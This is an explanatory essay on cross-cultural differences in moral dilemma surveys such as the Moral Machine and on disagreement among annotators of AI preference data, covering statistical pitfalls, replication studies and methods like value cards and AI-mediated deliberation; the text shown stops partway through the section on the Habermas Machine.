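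This defense is convincing for elections, where each vote counts once and voters must choose whole candidates. A moral survey has no natural equivalent of a vote total. The AMCE is suitable for a regulator who wants to know how often a rule would match the public's choices across a certain mix of accidents, provided the survey uses that mix. It does not measure whether most people think gender should count.

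### Reference categories

When a feature has more than two values, researchers usually report each effect relative to a reference category. The choice of category can reverse a gap between groups. In the next invented example, children, adults and elderly people appear equally often, and each is paired with the other two equally often.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Children survive | 70% | 70% |
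| Adults survive | 50% | 60% |
| Elderly people survive | 30% | 20% |
| Effect of being a child rather than elderly | +40 points | +50 points |
| Effect of being a child rather than an adult | +20 points | +10 points |

Country B seems to favor children more when elderly people are the reference category, but country A seems to when adults are. Yet children survive equally often in both countries, which differ only in how often adults and elderly people survive. Each effect is the difference between children's survival rate and the reference category's, so a gap in the effect between countries can come from either rate. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the survival rates themselves, which they call marginal means.

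The Moral Machine's nine main effects don't have this problem because each compares only two sides. Switching the reference side would reverse the sign in every country but leave the gaps the same size. Its estimates for individual characters, which use an adult man or woman as the reference, do have the problem. Worldwide, a girl was 15 points more likely to survive than an adult, and a cat was 16 points less likely. If a researcher calculated these effects for each country, girls and cats would both seem to fare worse wherever people were more protective of adults.

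Tests of statistical significance can also create an apparent gap. Suppose an effect is 10 points in country A, with a margin of error of 6, and 7 points in country B, with a margin of 8. Only the first differs significantly from zero, so a careless researcher might report that the preference exists in A but not in B. But the two effects differ by 3 points, with a margin of about 10, so the data provide no good evidence of a gap.

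Testing many traits also produces false gaps. Awad and colleagues tested six personal traits against nine features, for 54 combinations. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about three results would be significant by chance if no trait mattered. The researchers guarded against this with thresholds of 1 percent and lower.

### One reward model for everyone

Developers of AI systems often do the opposite and ignore groups. They train one reward model on all annotators' comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose half the annotators belong to a group in which 80 percent prefer reply A to reply B, and half to a group in which only 20 percent do. Overall, A wins half of the comparisons, so the reward model gives both replies the same score, just as it would if every annotator were indifferent. Separate models for each group would score A 1.39 higher than B for the first group and 1.39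 lower for the second.

Pooling has this effect only when the reward model's input doesn't show the difference between the groups. If religious users mention their church when they write to the chatbot, the model can learn to score religious replies higher for those messages. It can't learn to do this for a message like "I'm struggling with a loss," which doesn't show whether the user is religious.

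With three or more replies, a pooled model can also reverse the majority's preference, much as an AMCE can. Suppose 60 religious annotators rank a religious reply first, a secular one second and a curt one last. Another 40 annotators rank the secular reply first, the curt one second and the religious one last. If each pair of replies appears equally often, a pooled model can score the secular reply above the religious one, even though 60 of the 100 annotators prefer the religious reply.

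| Reply | Wins against religious | Wins against secular | Wins against curt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Secular | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Curt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The last column is the Borda count, which determines the ranking when annotators differ in hidden ways. The secular reply therefore gets the highest score, although 60 percent of annotators prefer the religious one. If the developer had left out the curt reply, the religious reply would have scored higher.

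The secular reply may well be the better choice here, because no annotator ranks it last, while 40 percent like the religious reply even less than the curt one. But the order depends on which other replies happened to be in the dataset, not on a deliberate decision by the developer to compromise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose making such divisions visible by having the reward model estimate a distribution of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A developer who sees a wide distribution can tell that people may disagree about the reply, but not who disagrees.

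Training a separate model for each group would answer that question, but small samples produce false differences between groups. Suppose 60 percent of people in each of two countries prefer reply A, and a dataset contains 20 randomly chosen people from each, which is PRISM's average per country. The measured shares would typically differ by about 12 points by chance alone. A developer who trained one model per country would then be training chatbots to reflect a cultural difference that doesn't exist.

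### How much groups explain

One way to judge whether groups matter is to calculate how much of the variation in people's answers they explain. For two groups of equal size, where shares p and q choose an option and m is the average of p and q, the calculation is:

share of variation explained = [(p − q) / 2]² / [m(1 − m)]

The share of variation explained by group membership ranges from 0, when the groups have the same average, to 1, when knowing someone's group is enough to predict their answer. If 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another think a self-driving car should spare the young, membership explains only 1 percent of the variation. Two people from different groups would disagree 50 percent of the time, compared with an average of 49 percent for two people from the same group.

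The Moral Machine's figures allow a similar calculation for real groups. The country estimates are upper limits because they assume that about half of all visitors live in the country with the weakest preference and half in the country with the strongest.

| Group | Decision | Gap | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Sparing women | 6 points | About 0.3% |
| Countries | Sparing the young | About 10 points at most | At most about 1.3% |
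| Countries | Sparing humans over pets | About 20 points at most | At most about 5% |

These figures are compatible with the strong national patterns that Awad and colleagues report. Across 87 countries, for instance, a measure of cultural individualism had a correlation of 0.43 with a country's preference for the young. That correlation compares national averages, which remove nearly all the variation between individuals. The averages can therefore show a clear pattern even when people within each country disagree almost as much as people in the world as a whole.

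Inconsistent answers lower the share of variation that group membership can explain. Suppose everyone in one group prefers to spare the young and everyone in another prefers to spare the old, but 15 percent of recorded answers contradict the respondent's preference. Measured support for sparing the young would be 85 percent in one group and 15 percent in the other, and membership would explain only 49 percent of the variation instead of all of it. In the Moral Machine, some of the unexplained variation also comes from the dilemmas, since the same visitor may spare a child who crosses legally but not one who jaywalks. A low explained share therefore doesn't prove that the rest is moral disagreement between individuals.

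The same reasoning applies to ratings of AI responses. In the earlier invented example of toxicity ratings, two groups averaged 4.2 and 3.8 on a five-point scale. If the groups are equally large, group membership explains about 3 percent of the variation in ratings.

The share of variation explained by group membership indicates how much a developer could gain from separate models for each group. If 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another prefer reply A, a pooled model that always predicts A is right 55 percent of the time. Separate models are right 60 percent of the time for the first group and 50 percent for the second, which also averages 55 percent. The gain is large only when groups differ sharply. If 80 percent of religious annotators and 30 percent of non-religious ones prefer a spiritual reply, religion explains about 25 percent of the variation, and separate models raise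 accuracy from 55 to 75 percent.

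## Differences between countries under other methods

The differences the Moral Machine found between countries come from visitors to a single website who chose to take part, and careful analysis can't remove a bias already in their answers. A better check is to survey other people with other methods and see which differences reappear. In the largest studies of this kind, participants judge whether someone should sacrifice one person to save several, or how a car should distribute small risks in ordinary traffic. These studies can show whether countries differ on sacrifice and risk, but they don't repeat the Moral Machine's questions about age, gender and status, so they give only indirect evidence about differences such as the Eastern cluster's weaker preference for sparing the young.

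### Three trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode without self-driving cars. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analyzed the answers that 70,000 visitors gave in this mode between June 2017 and March 2019. In each of the mode's three dilemmas, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people, and a man in blue can save them, but one other person will die if he does.

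Two of them, Switch and Footbridge, are the dilemmas from the foreign-language experiments. He can divert the car in Switch and push someone into its path in Footbridge. In the third, Loop, he can divert the car onto a side track that leads back to the five, who would survive only because the body of the one person on that track would stop the car. Visitors saw the dilemmas in random order and answered "What should the man in blue do?" by choosing between two pictures.

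On average across countries, 81 percent of visitors chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Many Labs 2, an earlier project that recruited its own participants in 19 countries, found more support for the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop in 17 of them. The difference was statistically significant in 11 of those 17. The other two countries had very small samples, and neither result was significant.

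Countries differed much more in how often people accepted the sacrifice. To see whether chance could explain this, Awad and colleagues looked at how the results varied with sample size. The drop in acceptance from Switch to Loop varied a lot among countries with few visitors but was nearly the same in countries with many, as expected from random error. The drop from Loop to Footbridge varied more among the countries with many visitors, so random error can't explain that variation.

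Careless answers are also unlikely to explain the differences between countries. If 15 percent of a country's answers were the opposite of what people preferred, acceptance would fall from 81 to about 72 percent in Switch but stay at about 51 percent in Footbridge. Errors alone would make countries look different in Switch and nearly identical in Footbridge, yet the researchers found strong differences in Footbridge too.

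Visitors from Eastern countries generally accepted the sacrifice less often than those from Western countries. But acceptance in the US was among the highest in the West, and acceptance in China and Japan was among the lowest in the East. Earlier studies that compared only the US with China or Japan may therefore have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

### Relational mobility

Awad and colleagues tried to explain the country differences by relational mobility, which is how freely people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. People who keep the same friends and partners for life have more to lose by offending them. Other research had found that people trust someone less if that person approves of sacrificing one person to save several. People in societies with low relational mobility therefore have more reason to avoid that opinion.

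The researchers had data on relational mobility for 23 of the countries. Visitors in countries with higher relational mobility accepted the sacrifice more often, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The relationship remained when the researchers accounted for individualism, national income and religiosity.

The opposite result would also have been easy to explain. People compete harder for partners where they can change them freely, so an opinion that makes someone seem untrustworthy might do that person more harm there. The research on trust also came only from Western countries with high relational mobility. The relationship depends mostly on Asia, where the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.95 but came from only six countries. With so few, the 95 percent confidence interval for Loop runs from 0.05 to 0.98.

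Even if the explanation is correct, people's values may not differ between countries. Awad and colleagues allow that social pressure might make the sacrifice unthinkable to people, or might only stop them from admitting that they approve of it. In the second case, the measured gap would be an artifact, because people in some countries would be hiding their views more than people in others. Mayer and colleagues used an indirect questioning method in Germany that could help distinguish these cases if researchers used it in countries with low and high relational mobility.

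### What the 42-country study shares with the Moral Machine

Self-selection is as much of a problem here as in the Moral Machine's main dilemmas. About 20,000 visitors to the Classic mode filled in a demographic questionnaire. Of these, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were younger than 32 and 73 percent had a college education. They also leaned left, and their religiosity averaged 25 on a scale from 0 (not religious) to 100. If young, secular graduates differ from their compatriots more in China than in the United States, the measured gap between the two countries will be wrong.

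The Classic mode avoids some of the website's other problems. A written description accompanied the pictures, so misread icons matter less. The two options are also less restrictive than a choice between a man and a woman, because the man in blue must either act or not act. But a visitor who thinks both are permissible still can't say so.

Language may have had some influence. Of the ten Asian countries and territories in the study, Vietnam, Israel, Turkey and India had the highest average acceptance. The site offered the dilemmas in ten languages, but not in Vietnamese, Hebrew, Turkish or Hindi. Visitors in the other six (Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China) could read the dilemmas in a main local language.

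This pattern would fit the foreign-language effect, which makes people somewhat more willing to push someone off a footbridge. But the effect is close to zero for the Switch dilemma, where acceptance was related to relational mobility at least as strongly as in Footbridge. The four most accepting places also differ from the other six in many ways besides language. Reading in a second language may have widened the differences within Asia, but it probably did not create them.

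### China and Russia

Self-selection is unlikely to explain the direction of the gap between China and the United States, because the gap appears in random samples as well as among the website's volunteers. Awad and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Ahlenius and Tännsjö, which used random samples of 1,000 people in the United States, China and Russia. Chinese respondents accepted the sacrifice less often than Americans and Russians in all three dilemmas. Gold, Colman and Pulford found in 2014 that Chinese participants were also less likely than British ones to accept it in Switch.

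The evidence for a gap between Russia and the West is weaker. A 2016 study by Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser used three dilemmas, and in each one Russians accepted the sacrifice less often than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons. Ahlenius and Tännsjö, with a larger sample, found no such difference between Russians and Americans.

Even with random sampling, translation could affect the results. For example, the Chinese word for "acceptable" might set a stricter standard than the English one. The result for China also does not confirm the Moral Machine's finding about age, because none of the three dilemmas mentions anyone's age.

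Online surveys hardly reach some populations. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to put the greater good above a moral rule. However, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* quotes a review of 14 studies that called the evidence for differences between cultures "rather mixed" but considered such differences plausible.

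### A replication in 45 countries

The largest study that did not depend on the Moral Machine's visitors was *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022), in which a collaboration of more than 200 researchers collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries. It repeated experiments by Greene and colleagues from 2009 that tested two possible reasons why people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to save others. One is personal force, meaning that the killer uses their own physical strength. The other is intention, meaning that the victim's death is necessary to save the others rather than a side effect.

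Each participant rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how acceptable a sacrifice was in a trolley dilemma and in a similar dilemma about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea. The researchers compared Western, Eastern and Southern clusters of countries, using the same three labels as the Moral Machine study.

Personal force and intention each made a sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters, in both the trolley and the speedboat dilemmas. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people in all 45 countries found the sacrifice more acceptable in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma. The 42-country study found the same order with different participants and a different scale.

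Bago and colleagues could not establish that a third result from Greene and colleagues holds everywhere. In the original American study, personal force mattered more when the killing was also intentional. Bago and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't, and counted a factor above 10 as strong evidence. The table shows their results for the trolley dilemmas.

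| Cluster | Only people unfamiliar with the trolley problem | Including people familiar with it |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 150 billion | 1.28 × 10³⁰ |
| Southern | 9.4 | 3.1 million |
| Eastern | 0.6 | 2.9 |

In the speedboat dilemmas, the evidence was strong in the Western cluster but inconclusive in the other two, with factors between 0.4 and 1.1.

These results do not rule out the effect outside the West. The Southern cluster had only 690 of the 1,800 participants the researchers had planned for in this part of the study. Its factor of 9.4 was just below the threshold of 10, and a slightly different statistical assumption would have put it above. In the Eastern cluster, the evidence for the trolley dilemmas became strong when the researchers included every participant. Also, finding strong evidence in one cluster and weak evidence in another does not show that the clusters differ.

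The exclusions also create a selection problem. The main analysis left out 80.6 percent of participants, partly because many already knew the trolley problem, leaving about 5,300 people. People who have never heard of the trolley problem may be unusual in a country where it is famous but typical elsewhere. The effects of personal force and intention are more trustworthy because they appeared in every cluster with and without these exclusions.

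Bago and colleagues also predicted that personal force and intention would matter more in more collectivist countries, where the culture tends to put the group before the individual, but the results were inconclusive. They found no evidence that people in these countries rated sacrifices as less acceptable overall. This finding weakens the general claim that collectivist cultures reject such sacrifices, but it does not contradict the 42-country study, because relational mobility and collectivism are different traits.

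Both studies give better evidence about how people rank the dilemmas than about how countries differ in overall acceptance. For example, a habit of giving high ratings raises a country's average but does not change how its respondents rank the dilemmas.

### Moral distance and cultural distance

Countries whose answers to the World Values Survey differ more from those of the United States also tend to differ more from it in the Moral Machine. This is the Moral Machine researchers' main evidence that the differences they found between countries are real. The rank correlation is 0.49, so one ranking accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other (0.49² = 0.24).

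The correlation is notable because the two sources collected their data so differently. The World Values Survey mostly uses in-person interviews with samples meant to represent a whole population, so it does not share the website's self-selection. Differences in how people use rating scales are also unlikely to explain the correlation, because they could affect answers to the World Values Survey but not the Moral Machine's forced choices.

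Random error of the same size in every country would weaken this correlation, not produce it. But the Moral Machine's national samples differ enormously in size, so the error is much larger in some countries than in others. Because a distance can't be negative, errors tend to increase it instead of canceling out. If a country's true AMCE for age differed from the American one by 0.05, the measured difference would be close to 0.05 with hundreds of thousands of visitors, but typically about 0.08 with 101 visitors, the smallest national sample.

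If countries culturally distant from the United States also had fewer visitors, their smaller samples would make them look morally distant too. This is plausible because the website was at first available only in English. Researchers could check by repeating the calculation with only the larger national samples, much as the 42-country study compared countries with few and many visitors.

Differences in reliability could have the same effect if visitors from culturally distant countries chose the wrong picture more often than Americans did, perhaps because more of them had to read the site in a second language.

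Self-selection could raise or lower the correlation. Visitors from a distant country may be more like Americans than their compatriots are, since they are young, educated and comfortable with an American website. In that case the Moral Machine understates how much countries differ. But if only a small and unusual part of the population was online, those visitors could differ from Americans in ways that most of their compatriots do not.

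The correlation is therefore reasonable evidence that culture causes some of the differences between countries, but it can't show which ones. It combines all nine features into one distance, so it could be just as high if the differences over sparing women were real and those over age were not. It also measures distance only from the United States, and two countries equally far from the United States can still disagree sharply with each other.

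Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden (2026), in *Trust in Moral Machines*, used the three clusters to choose countries for their experiment and recruited 300 people each in the United States, Mexico and China. They varied how autonomous a car was, whether it protected its passengers or served the greater good, and how severe the accident was. This produced eight versions, so only about 38 people per country saw each one. The study also can't test whether the clusters are real, because it included only one country from each, and a difference between Mexico and China may be specific to those two countries.

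### How a car should distribute risk

Real cars constantly affect how much danger other people are in, even though they are almost never in situations where someone has to die. For example, a car that moves away from a truck may get closer to a cyclist. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how a self-driving car should distribute such risks. Participants adjusted the sideways position of the car, which was empty in some scenarios and carried passengers in others.

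The answers were very similar across countries. In every country, the vast majority of people considered both the probability of an accident and its severity. The average weight people gave to each hardly differed between countries. No country's respondents favored cyclists more than their greater vulnerability would justify.

In crash dilemmas, people tend to approve of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but they would prefer to ride in a car that protects them. Krügel and Uhl also did not find this conflict in any of the eight countries in everyday traffic, where the risk to the passenger is small.

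This agreement conflicts with the Moral Machine less directly than it may seem to. The Moral Machine also found that people in nearly every country leaned the same way on the main features. Its largest country differences concerned age, social status, pets and the like, while Krügel and Uhl's findings concern probability, severity and the type of vehicle. Similar national averages can also hide disagreement within each country.

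A question about lane position may also make a real disagreement look small. In the earlier example, a child's life counts as much as three elderly lives in country A and one and a half in country B. If people had to choose between saving one child and saving two elderly people, the gap between the countries would be 100 percentage points.

Now suppose that the car drives between the child and the two elderly people and only has to choose its position, and that the probability of hitting someone doubles with every 10 centimeters it moves toward them. Let w be the value of the child's life divided by the combined value of the two elderly lives, and let d be how many centimeters the car moves from the middle, away from the child. The expected harm is proportional to:

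w × 2^(−d/10) + 2^(d/10)

The first term is the danger to the child and the second is the danger to the elderly people. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

d = 5 × log₂(w)

In country A, w is 3/2, so people would move the car 2.9 centimeters away from the child. In country B, w is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and they would move it 2.1 centimeters away from the elderly people. The difference in values that completely divided the countries in the forced choice now separates their answers by 5 centimeters. A researcher could easily conclude that the countries hardly differ.

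Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus is easier to establish on the ethics of risk than on the ethics of crashes, and their results support this. Agreement on risk might be enough for a manufacturer or regulator. If people's values lead them to place the car in nearly the same position on the road, they can accept the same car without agreeing on what a child's life is worth. The results don't show that the country differences in crash dilemmas are false. To test that, researchers would need to ask the same people both kinds of question, with the same victims in each.

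Answers to some questions about ordinary driving also differ between countries. *Cross-cultural differences in the acceptance of decisions of automated vehicles* reports an online experiment in China, Germany, Japan and the United States. Participants read four short descriptions in which a car either overtook or stayed in its lane, with a large or small hindrance to another driver. They rated how acceptable the decision was, and the ratings depended on their cultural background as well as on the decision. Some of that difference may come from how people in each country use rating scales. But hindering another driver is also a matter of courtesy, and cultures may differ more about courtesy than about the value of avoiding deaths.

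### Which differences persist

The 42-country study, the replication by Bago and colleagues, and the eight-country risk study do not test what happens when people can tell a car to ignore age, an option that greatly changed the average answer in Bigman and Gray's American and British samples. Studies of a single country can't fill this gap on their own, because comparing countries requires asking the same question in each. For example, *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice* (2026) used a choice experiment with 1,032 Koreans to study how a car's crash rules, liability for accidents, and safety affect whether people would adopt it.

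The table compares the main findings with the evidence from other methods.

| Countries | Finding | Other method | Did the difference persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | Chinese visitors to the website accept sacrifices less often | Random samples of 1,000 people | Yes, in all three dilemmas |
| Russia and Western countries | Russians accept sacrifices less often in one study | Random samples of 1,000 people in Russia and the United States | No |
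| 42 countries | Same order of Switch, Loop and Footbridge | Separately recruited participants in 19 and 45 countries | There was no difference in order, and the other studies mostly agree |
| Western, Eastern and Southern clusters | Personal force matters more when the killing is intentional, with clear evidence only in the West | Speedboat dilemmas and different exclusion rules | Unclear, because the evidence outside the West depends on the analysis |
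| Eight countries | Similar weighing of probability and severity | Acceptance ratings of overtaking in four countries | Ratings differed by culture, but the question was different |
| Eastern cluster and other countries | Weaker preference for sparing the young in the Moral Machine | Trolley dilemmas and lane positions | Not tested, because these studies did not compare young and old victims |

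## Disagreement about AI responses under other methods

Each preference dataset has its own messages, replies and scales, so researchers can rarely check whether a particular disagreement found in one reappears in another. Chatbot research has no shared question like the trolley problem, which many teams have put to people in dozens of countries. But researchers have tested whether the same kinds of disagreement appear when people see more varied replies, explain their reasons or exchange views with others.

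### What annotators disagree about

Kirk and colleagues asked each PRISM participant to have six conversations: two on any topic, two on something connected with their values, and two on something that divides people in their community or country. Participants brought up gender identity, abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict more often in the last kind, and were more likely to ask about recipes and travel when they could choose any topic.

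Before these conversations, participants used sliders to rate what matters in a language model. They largely agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed much less about whether it should align with people's values. The average was 54 and the standard deviation 26, so two randomly chosen participants would differ by about 29 points.

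That spread may partly reflect a lack of opinion, because the question is abstract and people with no view on it might well leave the slider near the middle. Participants' ratings were also only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring particular replies, although Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, models or task design may have weakened the link.

Disagreement about actual replies is harder to dismiss as an artifact of measurement. Kirk and colleagues examined clusters of nearly identical messages and found that people preferred different replies even when the question was the same. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

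Their finding that no model won a majority is weaker evidence of disagreement. The model that Americans chose most often would beat three randomly selected rivals only 45 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The result would be the same if everyone had identical tastes but the best model wrote the best reply only 45 percent of the time.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the same 150 prompts, which made the raters easier to compare. A language model had rewritten existing prompts at 11 levels, from harmless to clearly harmful, and the researchers took 84 percent of their set from the five middle levels. Annotators rated each prompt from 0 (comparable to a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (comparable to a question about trafficking children). They disagreed, for example, about a request for the objects that the academic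 literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Because most of the prompts are borderline, the dataset can show what people disagree about but not how often they would disagree about ordinary requests.

Features of a prompt, such as a risk of child harm or crime, explained about 27 percent of the variation in ratings, while annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 percent, or 7 percent when the researchers included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones.

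Ali and colleagues found the same gap between men and women in toxicity ratings of replies to gender-related prompts. Men in that study also rated the replies as less stereotyped, but they don't seem to give lower ratings in general, because men and women did not differ significantly in their ratings of helpfulness, sensitivity or emotional awareness.

However, separating men from women removes little of the disagreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 both among men and among women. It was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

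Ali and colleagues also report that raters disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases, but they counted any difference on the five-point scale as disagreement. If three people rated a reply, and each had a 50 percent chance of choosing "agree", a 25 percent chance of "strongly agree" and a 25 percent chance of "neutral", this measure would show disagreement 84 percent of the time, even though no two of them held opposite views.

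### Vague requests and matters of taste

Much of the disagreement in preference datasets has little to do with morality. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets based mostly on real users' requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other.

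The researchers read a sample of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
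| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

Annotators who have the same values can still disagree when a request is vague. For example, one user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described what such a server does, while the other began to act like one. Annotators who understood the request differently would prefer different replies, and a clearer request would probably end the disagreement. Disagreements about length are more likely to reflect taste. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply had 356 words and the other had 53.

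Moral conflict is most likely in the rows about refusals. For example, when a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one reply listed some and the other said that physical discipline is never acceptable. Such cases are common in MultiPref and nearly absent from HelpSteer2, perhaps because HelpSteer2 contains fewer sensitive requests. The amount of moral disagreement in a preference dataset may therefore depend as much on its prompts as on its annotators.

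These percentages are rough. The researchers built their list of causes from 100 disagreements per dataset and checked it on 50 more from each, with only moderate agreement about which causes applied. They also inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, so they could have attributed a choice to length when the annotator disliked a moral lecture in the longer reply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences instead of mistakes, but they didn't repeat questions, so they couldn't check whether each person's preferences stayed the same over time.

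### When the replies are too alike

Style may also dominate because the replies annotators compare often differ in little else. Suppose half of 100 annotators prefer a religious reply to a grieving user and half prefer a secular one. If both replies are secular and one is longer, 70 might choose the longer one. The dataset would then record a disagreement about length and none about religion. If one reply were religious and the other secular, the same annotators would split evenly over religion.

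Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, tested how often this happens. They focused on two dimensions that summarize much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

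The researchers prepared four replies to each of 60 everyday requests, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. Two replies represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default reply. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to match their countries' populations on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person chose among the four replies to 20 of the requests.

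In all five countries, people's choices centered on the balanced replies but spread widely in every direction. Almost all of the 21 language models the researchers tested leaned toward secular and self-expression values when they answered in English. Only 41 percent of participants scored within the models' range.

Some of the spread among people may come from chance. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores, leaving out choices of the default reply. About 70 percent of the requests concerned the two dimensions, so a typical participant had around seven choices on each. If everyone had picked one of the three prepared replies at random, about a quarter of the averages over seven choices would have been at least 0.2 away from 0.5. Chance affects the models' averages less because they cover all the relevant requests, and this difference could make people look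 more varied than models. But chance can't explain why nearly every model leaned the same way. Researchers could show how much people really differ by checking whether participants' choices on half of the requests predict their choices on the other half.

The evidence that ordinary datasets leave out certain values is stronger. When the researchers generated four replies to a request in the usual way, at least one reply expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time, and survival values 30 percent of the time. When they instead asked a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", without naming any values, these figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

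They also trained models on both kinds of reply, using the prompts from PRISM. GPT-4o, an AI model from OpenAI, made all the choices, always judging by the value being trained. With ordinary replies, fine-tuning barely moved a model toward that value. With the more varied replies, the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original model in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. Training on similar replies can therefore fail to instill a value even when every choice is based on it. Human annotators would also react to length and tone, so the improvement might be smaller with them.

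The researchers used this way of generating replies to build Community Alignment. Offering more varied replies probably uncovers some real disagreement, but it could also exaggerate how much disagreement matters in practice. People who would choose a religious reply may still be satisfied with a secular one if no religious reply is offered.

### Asking for the values behind an answer

Another approach is to ask people why they want a chatbot to answer in a certain way. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) recruited 500 people who matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a son who won't do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters used at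 the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

Participants first talked to GPT-4, another OpenAI model, about what the chatbot should consider. If they answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about their own past choices and what they had paid attention to. It then summarized their answers as a "values card". Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's, and other participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

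Participants seemed to agree surprisingly well. The graph contained only one small cycle, where the arrows led back to their starting point. The researchers left out about 4 percent of cases because they could not resolve the conflict. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89 percent considered its position fair.

Some of this agreement may come from the procedure. An arrow requires only a majority, so a substantial minority could reject every arrow in the graph. GPT-4 also proposed which value was wiser and wrote a story to make the change plausible. If it ranked the values consistently and most participants accepted its stories, the graph would have few cycles whatever people thought beforehand. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. They could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story for the opposite change in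 each pair and showing it to a different group.

The questions also made agreement easier. People who disagree about whether abortion is wrong can still agree that a chatbot should help a frightened girl think clearly. That agreement is useful to a developer, but it doesn't mean the procedure changed anyone's view of abortion. The study didn't measure opinions before and after the procedure, so it can't show whether agreement grew.

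Vague wording can produce agreement too. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize an earlier project in which members of the public voted on principles for a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic. One principle that won broad support was "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." People who disagree about which qualities are good can all vote for that. Values cards are more specific because they list what a person would pay attention to in a given situation.

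In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reports that it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its existing Model Spec, the document that sets out the intended behavior. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to the disagreements. According to LLMBase's news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the agreement was 80 percent and participants came from more than 50 countries.

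An average of 80 percent could result from one person in five rejecting OpenAI's position on every question, or from everyone accepting it on four questions out of five and rejecting it on the fifth. Members of the public disagree with one another only in the first case. Since the survey compares people's views with a document, it also doesn't measure whether people came to agree more with one another.

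In follow-up work by OpenAI, participants rated criteria for a good reply. A positive rating meant the model should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and a number from 0 to 10 showed how much the participant cared. Unlike a simple comparison of replies, these ratings can reveal when two people choose the same reply for opposite reasons. Participants could also add their own criteria, but nobody else rated these, so they can't show whether others agreed.

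### Discussion through an AI mediator

The best evidence on whether discussion reduces disagreement comes from a study of British political questions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Participants usually worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

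Each member first wrote a short opinion in private. A language model used the opinions to write many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election, and the members then ranked the leading statements themselves. They privately wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to produce revised statements for another vote.

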